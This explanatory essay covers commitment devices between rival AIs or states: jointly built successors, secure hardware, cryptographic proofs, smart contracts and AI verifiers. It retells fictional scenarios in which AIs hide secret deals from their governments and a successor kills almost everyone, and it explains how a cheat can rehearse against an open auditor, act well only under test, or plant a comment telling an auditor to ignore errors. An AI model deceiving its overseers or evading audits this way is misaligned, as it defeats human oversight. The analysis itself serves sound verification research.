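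If every unit gains equally from being transferred, a partial transfer is never the best choice for a party that cares only about its average payoff, because if handing over one unit is worth the risk, so is handing over the next. A partial transfer makes sense for such a party only when some units gain more than others. Suppose that 30 of A's 100 units are in dispute and that, if both sides transfer their disputed units, A's return on these doubles to 60. The other 70 would return only 80. Let *p* be the chance that the successor secretly serves B and returns nothing to A. A then expects 140(1 − *p*) from a full transfer and 60(1 − *p*) + 70 from a partial one. The full transfer is better if *p* is below 12.5%. Between 12.5% and 50%, A should hand over only the disputed units, and above 50% it should keep everything. This assumes that a hostile successor couldn't seize what A had kept, an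 assumption that is less likely to hold the more power the successor has.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race to build superhuman AI, describes a full transfer of this kind. By 2029 in the story, the United States and China have built huge arsenals under their AIs' guidance. The American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. They design it and its hardware together, and its official goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as both countries replace all the chips that run their old AIs.

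The story covers joint construction, step-by-step transfer and hidden reserves, but says little about how the AIs settle on their compromise or check that Consensus-1 will pursue it. According to an appendix, nobody can build such a successor today, but it should be easy once people know how to give superhuman AIs the goals they choose.

According to the same appendix, betrayal would be very risky partway through. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's. If each side's infrastructure counts as 100, the defector has 70 against 130. At 90% complete, it has 10 against 190. In the ten-step example, the last step was weak because the successor could do nothing about B's refusal. A successor that controls most of B's machines can respond with force, so the more dangerous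 time is the start, when the two sides are still about equal. Hiding a data centre also becomes riskier, because the treaty obliges the new AIs to hunt for it. This argument holds only if the successor is willing to fight its former owners and neither side has corrupted it.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario that changes some of the story's assumptions, describes something closer to a partial transfer. Three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of outer space, but they continue to exist. Consensus-1 needs chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until the first ones arrive, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and hope that undeclared machines make up less than 5% of the total. Two of the AIs also stay ready to attempt a takeover if the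 treaty collapses, a fallback that a full transfer would remove.

In *AI 2027*, the handover goes as planned but serves the AIs rather than their owners. Both AIs have goals their developers never intended, and Consensus-1 is a real compromise between those goals. The monitors can count chips but can't tell whose interests the new model serves, and in 2030 the model kills almost everyone. In the later scenario, one of the AIs reports the whole negotiation to the White House. The other two tell their governments only about the treaty, and they end up with three quarters of space.

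## Choosing a commitment device and its trust assumptions

Mediators, escrow devices and jointly built successors are all programs that run on a machine somebody owns. If B owns it, B could change the program after A has inspected it, feed it false inputs or read A's secrets from memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, A should delegate only if the chance that B controls the mediator is at most one half, and the limit is much lower if exploitation would hurt A badly. A and B therefore need to run the program where neither can alter it. Several devices offer this, but each requires the parties to trust something else.

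### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that hides and protects a running program, even from the machine's owner. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe its two main properties, isolation and remote attestation. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read and change anything that the programs above it do. Isolation takes that power away. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program is running, roughly as follows:

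1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret signing key.
2. When the chip loads the mediator into the protected area, it computes a fingerprint of the code.
3. A sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint.
4. A checks the signature against the maker's public records, and the fingerprint against that of the program both sides inspected.

The random number stops B from replaying an old attestation. A can then send its inputs through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The program there could be a mediator, a successor, or an AI model that audits one party for the other.

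This protection slows a model only slightly. NVIDIA's AI chips have supported it since 2024, and Allen and colleagues report a slowdown of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Every cryptographic method slows a large model far more.

Secure hardware also lets an agent promise to forget something. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that people can't forget on purpose, but software can if the hardware verifiably deletes what the software learned. This could help with the earlier problem that A weakens a hidden advantage by telling B about it. Each party could send a negotiating program into the protected area, where the two programs would exchange secrets and release only the agreed terms.

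The terms can still reveal a secret. In the earlier war example, B's payoff from fighting was 32, and the Nash solution gave A a share of (100 + *d*A − 32)/2, where *d*A was A's payoff from fighting. If the protected program announces a share of 63 for A, B can work out that *d*A is 58. The hardware also can't ensure that A's claims are true, so the negotiating programs would still need evidence they could check.

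### Code reviewers, chip makers and hosts

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the reviewers missed a backdoor, the chip will still correctly attest to the program containing it. A also needs to know that the reviewed source code produces the fingerprint the chip reports, which is another use for reproducible builds.

Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the design prevents a chip maker and a spy agency from producing a valid attestation for a fake environment. This would not necessarily expose a program already running elsewhere, but the fake environment could join a network unnoticed. Two companies might accept that risk, but two governments probably wouldn't if one of them had legal power over the chip maker.

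The parties also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. Chip makers designed these environments mainly to resist malicious software, and to protect much larger memories they moved to a form of encryption that turns identical data into identical ciphertext. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, exploits this by intercepting traffic between the processor and its memory. The hardware is still useful, but an attestation doesn't protect against someone with the right equipment and physical access. If B hosts the mediator, A should assume that B can break in if the prize is large enough. A and B could instead use a neutral data centre or a room that both guard. Some recent designs add evidence that the chip is in a registered, secured building, but the parties must then trust the building's operator.

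Software attacks have also succeeded. The ÆPIC Leak flaw let attackers without physical access extract secrets and forge attestations. A forged attestation looks exactly like a real one, so A might learn of the failure only from the maker's security notices, a leaked secret, or a payoff the agreed rule could not have produced.

A host can cheat even when the hardware works. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious host that can suppress, delay or reorder an agent's outputs, or show only the ones it likes, and its framework can verify only the outputs that arrive. Suppose B hosts a mediator that tosses a fair coin to decide which party gets a prize. If B ran the mediator up to five times and released the first result in its favour, it would win 97% of the time, and every attestation would be genuine. To prevent this, A and B could number each request, fix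 the randomness beforehand from secrets that both supply, and agree on what happens if no answer arrives by a deadline.

Grigor and colleagues observe that an agent's host often runs only a thin layer of code that sends prompts to a company's model over the internet. An attestation for that layer doesn't cover the model. A "web proof", a notarised record of the encrypted connection, can show that an answer came from the named company, and typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary request. The parties must still trust the company to run the model it advertises.

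### Spreading a secret over several providers

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who wants to sell an idea. The buyer won't pay without seeing it, but could take it once it has been shown. To solve this, each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware. The agents inspect the idea and bargain, and the hardware either releases the idea and the payment together or deletes everything. If the idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 without it, Nash bargaining gives a price of 70. If relying on one secure machine is too risky, the parties can divide a secret among several.

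To protect the idea, the parties encrypt it and split it between hardware from different providers, so that any *k* of them can recover it but fewer learn nothing useful. Suppose that each provider's breach has a chance *p* of detection, independently of the others, and that one detection exposes the whole group. If *k* providers collude to steal a secret worth *V*, they escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ and each gets *V*/*k*. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. Stealing doesn't pay if

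(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *V*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] × *C*

Solving for *V* gives the largest value that is safe:

*V* ≤ *k*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]*C* / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a detection chance of 0.5 and a penalty of $10 million, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10 million. If three providers must collude to steal it, the limit rises to 3 × 0.875 × 10 / 0.125 = $210 million. At that value, each colluding provider has a one in eight chance of gaining $70 million and a seven in eight chance of losing $10 million, so its expected gain and expected loss are both $8.75 million.

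In the paper's main text, the line before the formula is inconsistent with the formula. That line uses *p*ᵏ as the chance of detection, which would mean that the thieves get away unless every breach is detected. It would imply a limit of about $4.3 million for three providers, so adding providers would make the secret less safe. An appendix states the constraint in a way that matches the formula.

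The limit depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose three providers use the same chip design and one attacker finds a flaw in it. If the attacker can use the flaw on all three machines, keeps the whole secret, and faces a single 50% chance of detection, the limit falls back to $10 million. A and B should therefore choose providers with different chip makers, building operators and software, although such providers may be hard to find.

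A detection chance of one half is also optimistic. Stephenson and colleagues use 0.5% per breach in their estimate and assume that larger conspiracies attract extra attention. With a penalty of $7.5 billion per provider, roughly one provider's share of the future profits from selling secure computing, three providers could protect about $1 billion. If each provider's breach were detected independently, the same figures would give about $340 million. At the same detection chance, a single provider facing a $10 million penalty could safely hold only about $50,000.

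The same reasoning applies to a key that controls a successor, but only if someone can collect the penalty afterwards. A thief who takes over a successor that manages everything A and B own might not have to pay it. Splitting a secret also creates a risk of losing it. If any three of five providers can together recover the secret, the parties can still recover it after losing two providers, but not after losing three.

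### Replacing the mediator with a joint computation

In *multi-party computation*, several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. Suppose A, B and C want to know their total wealth, and A has 20. A splits this into three random numbers that add up to 20, such as 57, −81 and 44, then keeps one and sends one to each of the others. B and C do the same. Each party adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but nobody has seen anyone else's figure. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so that a single piece reveals nothing. Multiplication takes more messages, but with both operations the parties can compute anything a program can, including a mediator's rule.

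Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, study when players who will cheat if they benefit from it can replace a mediator by exchanging messages in this way. They can do so without cryptography or knowledge of each other's payoffs if the total number of players is more than three times the number who might cheat together, so guarding against a single cheat takes at least four players. Enough honest players can identify and correct a false message. Otherwise, when two players' messages conflict, each can accuse the other and nobody can tell who is lying.

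Two players can still approximate a mediator, but only if they use cryptography that neither can break. One of them will also learn the result first and can then stop replying, as in the earlier problem of swapping signed orders.

Even a perfect joint computation produces only advice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players could compute that both should cooperate, but B would still get 3 instead of 2 by defecting while A cooperates. The method can replace a mediator that recommends moves, but A and B need one that makes the moves for them.

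They can get closer by computing a signature instead of a recommendation. In *threshold signing*, the parties split a signing key so that nobody ever holds all of it. If A and B put their money in an account with such a key, the money moves only when both take part. This binds them wherever a signature is enough to control something, such as a bank account or access to a data centre. It can't stop B from misusing a machine that B can reach without a signature. Either party can also freeze the account by refusing to sign. They could avoid this by giving an outsider a third share and requiring any two of the three, but then the outsider and B could empty the account together.

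Running a large model under multi-party computation is extremely slow. Allen and colleagues cite about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a ruling of 500 tokens would take almost 42 hours. For now, the method is much better suited to short rules, such as the mediator's rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, than to an intelligent successor.

### Proving what a model computed

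A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a secret model first publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the owner can then prove that those weights produced it from a given prompt. With these proofs, A could host the mediator, and B could check every ruling without trusting A's machine or the chip maker.

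The computation needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. The survey by Allen and colleagues, from August 2026, cites proving times of around a minute for networks with about 18 million parameters. In November, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) described FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-parameter model. Song considers it the most efficient system before FlashProve-Next. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one high-end AI chip. Per chip, this takes about 72 times as much computation as normal inference, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

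*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. In its tests, proving an answer took 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates they would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses. That would matter for a company's private model, but not for a jointly built successor if both sides already have the weights.

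The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the system doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated answer still passes as a shorter answer. If the mediator's ruling is "Release the funds to A if the goods have arrived", a host who favours A could cut it off after "A" and the proof would still pass. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

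Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences that also make training runs hard to repeat. Sable's version of one model gives the same most likely next token as the original in only 86.3% of positions, though its versions of two other models score within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests. A and B should therefore test the whole-number version, since it will make the rulings that apply to them.

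A flaw in the proof system is more dangerous than a host that can't produce a proof, because everyone notices a missing proof but a false one would pass as valid. FlashProve's developers have proved its protocol correct with the proof assistant Lean, but Help Net Security notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A valid proof also doesn't make anyone obey the ruling, so the parties need something that acts only when it receives a valid proof.

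### Commitments that have to last

Almost every device in this section depends on cryptography, and a successor may need to keep its promises for decades. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods behind most of today's digital signatures and encrypted connections, though newer standards are designed to resist such attacks.

Even the newer standards may not be a safe basis for very long commitments between advanced AIs. Most estimates of cryptographic strength rest on what researchers have failed to break so far, and AI is now much better at finding attacks. One party might also discover a weakness first, keep it secret, and use it to forge attestations or sign orders in the other's name.

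Broken encryption can also do damage long after a deal has ended. If B copies A's encrypted secrets today, B can read them whenever the encryption fails. A forged signature is useful only while others still accept that type of signature, so A and B can limit the damage by changing algorithms in time. Their agreement should include a procedure for changing them. But anyone who can replace the algorithm can probably also rewrite the commitment, so both parties would have to approve the change. Either could then block an urgent repair.

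Combining devices that share a weakness gives less protection than it seems to. For example, an attested mediator that sends signed orders to a joint account might fail completely because of one bad signature scheme.

### Smart contracts

A *blockchain* is a public record that many computers maintain together. A *smart contract* is a program on that record. The computers all run it and agree on the result, so no single operator can change the outcome. It can hold digital money and pay it out by a rule that A and B wrote in advance, so it is well suited to escrow. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that researchers should test cooperative AI on such systems because trading programs already use them with very large sums at stake.

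Smart contracts can directly control only what is on the blockchain. They can't hold a data centre or find a hidden copy of an agent, though they can take a deposit from a party that breaks a promise. To check whether B has kept a promise in the outside world, a smart contract needs an *oracle*, a service that supplies outside data. Allen and colleagues stress that an oracle can show which source a report came from, but not that the source is right. The data on a blockchain are also public by default. And because every computer on the network repeats every calculation, a large model has to run off the blockchain.

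One way to use a large model anyway is to accept its result unless someone objects. One party runs the model, posts the answer and leaves a deposit. If another party disputes the answer in time, the two find the first step where their records differ, using the same halving search as for two mismatched training runs. The smart contract checks that single step, and the party that posted the answer loses its deposit if it cheated. This requires that honest runs give identical results, that somebody is watching, and that the deposit exceeds what a party could gain by cheating. Sun and colleagues warn that the approach fails when payoffs are occasionally enormous, and cite exploits that caused losses of $20 million, which a $1 million deposit would do little to deter.

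The main concern is the people who decide the order of transactions. A block producer has to add a commitment to the record before it takes effect. The producer can often read the commitment first, simulate what it will do, and insert its own transaction just before or after it. Suppose A's agent commits to buy an asset at any price up to 100, and the current price is 90. The producer can buy the asset at 90 and sell it to A at 100, so A pays 10 more than it would have, even though the smart contract followed its rule exactly.

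The order of commitments can also decide who wins a negotiation. In a game of chicken, the driver who first throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both drivers submit binding commitments to keep going straight, the producer chooses which takes effect first and could sell that position. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, perhaps by blocking the other side's messages, because the first to commit can take nearly all the gains from cooperation.

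Hiding the commitments until both are on the record would help. In the earlier lottery, A and B each picked heads or tails, and anyone who saw the other's pick first could choose the winner. On a blockchain, each could first publish a fingerprint of its pick combined with a long random number, then reveal the pick and the number once both fingerprints are on the record. The loser might refuse to reveal its pick, so silence has to count as losing. But then a producer who keeps A's message off the record until the deadline makes A lose. A long deadline makes this harder because many producers would have to take part.

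A can see afterwards that someone bought the asset just ahead of it, because the record is public. A missing message is harder to interpret, since either censorship or ordinary congestion could be the cause. The parties should also find out who can change the smart contract. Allen and colleagues report that many organisations that run on blockchains have a security council, a small group that can overturn votes. If a similar group can replace an escrow program, A and B are trusting that group.

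### Delegates and automatic mechanisms

A party can also bind itself by appointing someone with different incentives, which economists call *strategic delegation*. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market regardless of the effect on profits.

Suppose a company earns 10 if a rival stays out of its market, 5 if the rival enters and they share it, and 2 if they fight a price war. The rival gets 0 by staying out, 3 from sharing and −1 from a price war. The company's owner would rather share than fight, so the rival enters. A manager who cares only about market share would fight. If the rival knows that such a manager is in charge, it stays out and the owner gets 10.

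This works only if the rival can see the manager's instructions. Secret instructions can't influence the rival's decision, and once the rival has entered, the owner would want a manager who shares. The rival therefore has little reason to believe a mere claim that the manager will fight. It also has to know that the owner can't change the instructions later or add private ones. The instructions are therefore a commitment that the owner has to make credible by some other means.

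For AIs, the instructions might be in a delegate's weights, which the other side can't read. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one particular negotiation, using a procedure the other side can watch. But carrying out the deal may require a more general agent, which would again be opaque to the other side.

An automatic mechanism avoids this problem by being simple. Leskelä mentions a Soviet nuclear control system that could reportedly retaliate on sensor readings with very little human involvement. The Soviet government told outsiders little about the system, so it deterred them less than it could have. Such mechanisms can't handle events their designers didn't foresee. Unusual weather has contributed to false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches.

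Automatic mechanisms can represent a simple threat more easily than a complicated trade agreement. Leskelä thinks other commitments usually favour cooperation, because verifying them takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat can refuse to take part in verification. Attestation may weaken this protection, because the target will find it harder to remain ignorant of the threat if an extortionist can publish a signed statement that anyone can check in seconds.

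### The devices compared

| Device | What it can bind | What the parties must trust | Cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Any program, including a large model, as far as the program controls resources | Code reviewers, the chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Under 7% slower for an 8-billion-parameter model | Often not at all, though missing or late outputs are a warning |
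| Secret split over *k* providers | Use of a secret or a key | That *k* providers won't collude and don't share a flaw | Fees for several providers | Tampering records or a leaked secret |
| Multi-party computation | Nothing alone, but with a shared key, anything that needs a signature | For two parties, the cryptography; for larger groups, that few enough collude | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | One side stops replying |
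| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing alone, but it shows which model gave an answer | The cryptography and the proof software | About 72 to 94 times normal running cost for a 400-billion-parameter model | A missing proof is obvious, but a false one isn't |
| Smart contract | Digital assets and deposits | Most of the network's operators, those who order transactions, oracles and anyone who can change the program | A fee for every step of computation | Transactions just ahead of one's own, or messages that never reach the record |
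| Strategic delegate | Whatever the delegate controls | That the visible instructions are the real ones and the owner can't change them | Lost flexibility, and results the owner may not want | The delegate departs from its instructions |
| Automatic mechanism | One simple response | The sensors, and that nobody can disconnect it | Little to build, but false alarms can be disastrous | It acts at the wrong time or not at all |

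## Using a neutral verifier that reports and does not act

A and B may not need to hand over control of their resources. If A mainly worries about whether B will keep a promise, a verifier could examine B and report what it finds.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, information can be enough for agents to cooperate. The programs that cooperated by reading each other's code needed only the information that the other program would cooperate with them. A verifier could give this information to agents that can't read each other's code, and each could then cooperate only if the verifier reported that the other would do the same. But an agent can change its plans after the report, so the verifier has to check what the agent currently intends and also predict what it will do.

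### An arbitrator with more computing power

Leskelä calls her version of the verifier an arbitrator. Several agents of similar ability would build it together, so each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. It would have vastly more computing power than the agents it examined, and probably no goals of its own. Leskelä thinks agents might accept it more readily than a central power that punishes rule-breakers, because they would only have to believe that the ability to make credible promises is good for them on balance. They could also add a rule against using the arbitrator for extortion.

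Leskelä doubts that extra computing power would be enough, given how little humans understand of the worm *C. elegans*. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because researchers know the worm's wiring much better than the strength of each connection, whereas an arbitrator could have all of B's weights. It could then run copies of B in invented situations where B would benefit from betrayal. But B might recognise these as tests and behave well only in them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that tests from the outside can't reliably detect covert mechanisms, so evaluators need access to a model's internal computations. It proposes a secure way to provide this access, but researchers still have to build and test the tools for examining the model.

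Leskelä also worries about cost, because the arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it examined, and those agents would have to pay for it. Suppose it costs 1,500 a year to run and makes possible 1,000 deals a year, each worth 2 to the parties combined, so the agents gain 500 a year. If they then settle 800 of these deals permanently, the other 200 are worth only 400 a year, which is less than the arbitrator costs. Leskelä suggests that this may not matter, since agents might need an arbitrator mainly during an unstable early period, but that depends on the settled deals lasting without it.

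A network of agents that vouch for each other might take fewer resources. If A can read B because they share many components, and B knows C well from past dealings, B can vouch for C to A. But trust weakens with each added link. If each link is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of four links is about 81% reliable.

### A trusted model in place of a trusted person

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose a more modest verifier. In a *Trusted Capable Model Environment*, an AI model does a job that people would otherwise give to an outsider they both trusted. For example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on:

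- a model
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise
- a limit on inputs, such as 32-bit whole numbers
- a limit on outputs, so that only the words "first" and "second" can leave the system

Two millionaires can find out who is richer by each privately sending their wealth to a neutral verifier, which tells both of them only the answer. They should also limit how often they ask, because a millionaire who could repeat the question with false numbers would need at most 32 rounds to work out the other's exact wealth, by halving the range each time.

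The environment must meet three requirements. It must have no memory, so that it can't leak one user's data to another or treat people differently because of past visits. It must control the flow of information by fixing in advance how data can enter and leave, and by letting users check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. Its model must be trustworthy and able to do the task. Shumailov and colleagues write that developers can so far only partly meet each requirement.

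Cryptographers solved the millionaires' problem in 1982, and their methods are still better for small, precise calculations. A model is more useful when nobody can write the question as a formula. Two research groups could learn whether their unpublished projects compete, or a regulator could check, without seeing a company's code, whether the company stores passwords safely. The guarantee is weaker, because the parties rely on a model's judgement instead of a hard mathematical problem.

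Shumailov and colleagues also tried a task with an exact answer, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a colouring of a network gave every pair of connected points different colours. The model was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote a correct program for the check more often than that. Current models are far more capable, but a short program that both parties can read is still the better choice for a task like this.

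Secure hardware can stop outsiders from reading a model's memory, but its answers can still reveal secrets. Duddu and He (2026) tested this with three small models on three tasks in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. When they asked questions designed to extract protected details, 49% to 100% of the answers leaked some. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The share of answers that leaked fell to 4% or less. Answering took two or three seconds, the check took 8.6, and a rewrite took another 29.

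The figure for paraphrased leaks may be too low, because the model that counted them was another copy of the one that filtered the answers and probably missed the same kinds of leak. The count of word-for-word leaks didn't depend on a model's judgement, and it fell by about as much.

### A jointly signed audit

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a way for two parties to use such a model when they distrust each other. Suppose a company's staff use an AI lab's chatbot. The lab wants to check their conversations for misuse, and the company wants to be sure that the lab checks for nothing else. They could proceed like this:

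1. Both sign a plan that lists the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and what each party will learn.
2. Each encrypts its private data so that only the program inside the secure hardware can read it.
3. The hardware attests that it is running the agreed program, which uses an open model that both can examine.
4. The program rejects any question outside the plan.
5. It releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as a single yes or no.

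Neither side can change the plan without a new signature from the other. The developers have built a working prototype. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and the lab may ask only how many conversations are about work and how many are personal. The lab receives the totals but none of the text.

The prototype also handles appeals. A party that thinks the model has wrongly flagged it can correct a small error in its data, such as a misspelled name, and run the check again, or it can propose another question whose answer would clear it. The appeal runs inside the same hardware, under prompts that both sides have signed, and a public log records every appeal, including those that fail. An honest party should need only an occasional correction, so a cheat who keeps trying different excuses will stand out in the log.

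The developers argue that if a flag is wrong, evidence of the error must exist somewhere. This is plausible for flags about past conversations but less so for flags about intentions. If a verifier wrongly reports that B plans to defect, B may have only its own word as evidence.

The developers say the prototype can run example plans from start to finish on real secure hardware, but that no one has yet tested it by trying to break its guarantees. The demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and see the data, and a restart may erase the plans. The developers have only partly explored how two parties would agree on a plan, and either party might slip a loophole into it, as with a successor's specification.

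*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) offers some evidence on how well an AI auditor can judge private material. The auditor reads a private codebase and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Another AI breaks a broad question into many narrow ones and draws a conclusion from the answers. Rowstron tested this on 21 published research projects, treating their code as private. The system concluded that the code fully matched the paper in 18 cases. When Rowstron paired each project's code with a different project's paper, the system found no match in any of the 21 cases.

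A completely wrong paper is easy to spot. It is more impressive that the system noticed that the code did not yet contain the limits on questions described in a draft of Rowstron's own paper. The system was less consistent on three questions about the code alone, where 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers, although the code was the same. If B could repeat an audit whenever it liked, it might keep trying until it passed. The experiment also provides little evidence about secrecy, because Rowstron only simulated the secure hardware and used an outside company's model.

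Restricting the answers limits what the questioner can learn. With four possible answers, each question reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80, too few to extract a 256-bit secret key. Four such sessions would be enough, however, so the limit has to apply to the total across all sessions.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose A has 1,000 possible partners and 10% of them intend to cheat. A verifier flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest partners, so it flags 90 cheats and 45 honest partners, and passes 10 cheats and 855 honest partners. About 1.2% of the partners that pass are cheats (10 of 865). About 67% of the flagged partners are cheats (90 of 135), so one in three flagged partners is honest.

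Appeals would change both figures. If appeals clear 80% of the wrongly flagged partners but also 20% of the flagged cheats, a partner that is still flagged has an 89% chance of being a cheat. A partner that passes then has a 3% chance of being one, instead of 1.2%.

These figures apply only if a cheat faces the verifier unprepared. If the verifier uses an open model, B can run an identical copy on its own computers and try different versions of its records until one passes. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, B has a 90% chance of finding one within 22 tries. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason an open model may not be the best choice. The public log of appeals doesn't help, because B rehearses in private.

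The table shows what happens as rehearsal makes cheats harder to catch. In the last column, A gets 2 from cooperating with an honest partner, −8 from cooperating with a cheat, and 1 from making no deal. Without a verifier, A would average 1 by cooperating with everyone, the same as it would get by making no deals.

| Cheats that the verifier flags | Chance of cheating after a pass | Chance of cheating after a flag | A's average from cooperating after a pass |
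|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% | 1.88 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% | 1.45 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% | 1.05 |
| 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, every cheat has rehearsed successfully and the verifier flags only honest partners. A would do slightly better to ignore it.

A might not notice the change. If the verifier's detection rate drops from 90% to 10%, the number of flags falls from 135 to 55, close to the 50 there would be if every cheat had reformed instead. A verifier that has stopped working can therefore look like one that has deterred almost everybody. A could send in test cases it knows are dishonest, but they would reveal the problem only if someone had rehearsed them as carefully as a real cheat does.

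The prototype's developers suggest listing several models in the plan and choosing one at random for each run. Suppose the plan lists five models, and B rehearses a version of its records against one of them until that model passes it. If each of the other four had a 10% chance of passing that version, it would pass about 28% of the time. B could instead rehearse against all five, and if their errors were independent, it would need about 100,000 tries on average to find a version that fooled them all. An AI might be able to make that many tries, and similar models probably share many errors, which would reduce the number needed. Each party could also add a private filter that the other can't rehearse against, but this gives a secret program access to the other side's data, so the plan has to restrict what the filter can send out.

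B could also hide an instruction in its files, such as a comment that tells the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that this may sometimes work. The system fixes a fingerprint of every file before the audit and keeps a signed record of what the auditor read, so the trick leaves evidence. The threat of a lawsuit might deter a company, but it would do less to deter an AI that stood to gain control of everything from a single betrayal, or one that no court could punish.

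### Proving that nothing else happened

It is much easier to prove that a stated process took place than to prove that nothing else did. B needs only one good piece of evidence that the process happened, but to rule out anything else, it has to account for every place where something could have happened. For example, an attestation can show that a lab ran the agreed check on a set of conversations, but not that the lab has no second copy of them on another machine.

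Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with this difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency traces its efforts to detect undeclared nuclear activities to the early 1990s, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that checking a country's declarations was not enough. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 countries with comprehensive agreements had accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more information and places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

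The prototype's developers propose that a human auditor first inspect a lab's systems, choose which questions to automate, and return regularly to confirm that the automated checks are still connected. This would make secret activity harder, but the auditor can search only the systems the lab reveals or the auditor finds.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how a stricter check between rival countries might work. Devices on the network cables would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving each group of AI chips, and the owner would keep the data. Later, the verifier would pick fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a sealed facility. The facility would repeat the computation and check that it explained the traffic.

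Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a tight deadline. A machine with other data hidden in its memory would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours.

Random sampling, like partial checks of a training run, could easily miss a single forbidden computation, and it covers only the machines that inspectors know about. Cankaya expects cheaters to practice on replicas here too, but they would have to defeat several different checks on every attempt, and one failure could expose them.

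A failed check may not prove cheating, since a hardware fault or a bug in the verifier's software could also cause a mismatch. The checks deter cheating much less if B can plausibly blame every mismatch on a fault, but if A treats every fault as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how they will investigate mismatches and how much each must disclose as an investigation continues.

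### Who verifies the verifier?

A verifier helps only if A and B have better reason to trust it than to trust each other. The usual reason given is that one open system is easier to examine than many closed ones. The verifier has no secrets to protect, so its builders can publish everything about it. It also reduces the number of inspections. If 20 agents inspect each other directly, they need 380 inspections, because each has to examine 19 others. With a verifier they need 40, because each agent examines the verifier and the verifier examines each agent. The agents also keep their secrets from one another, since only the verifier sees inside them.

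This argument works well for a short program but less well for a large model, whose weights are as hard to read as those of the agents it examines. If all the agents share one verifier, a cheat who finds a way past it can deceive all 19 others, whereas separate inspectors might make different mistakes. Because the verifier is open to examination, a cheat can also easily practice deceiving it beforehand.

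Zero-knowledge proofs can't eliminate the problem either. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything (2025)*, which proposes using them to audit software, acknowledges that they only move trust from the audited party to the cryptography and the link between the proof and the system it describes.

Cankaya's solution is to use three computers instead of a single machine that everyone trusts. A, B and a third party would each supply one, with parts from a different source. All three would receive the same data and run the same check, and no result would leave the facility unless they agreed. A false report in B's favour would have to get past A's own computer. However, either side can block a result by making its computer disagree. Each deliberate disagreement can also leak one bit of secret information, so the parties need to limit how many disagreements they will tolerate.

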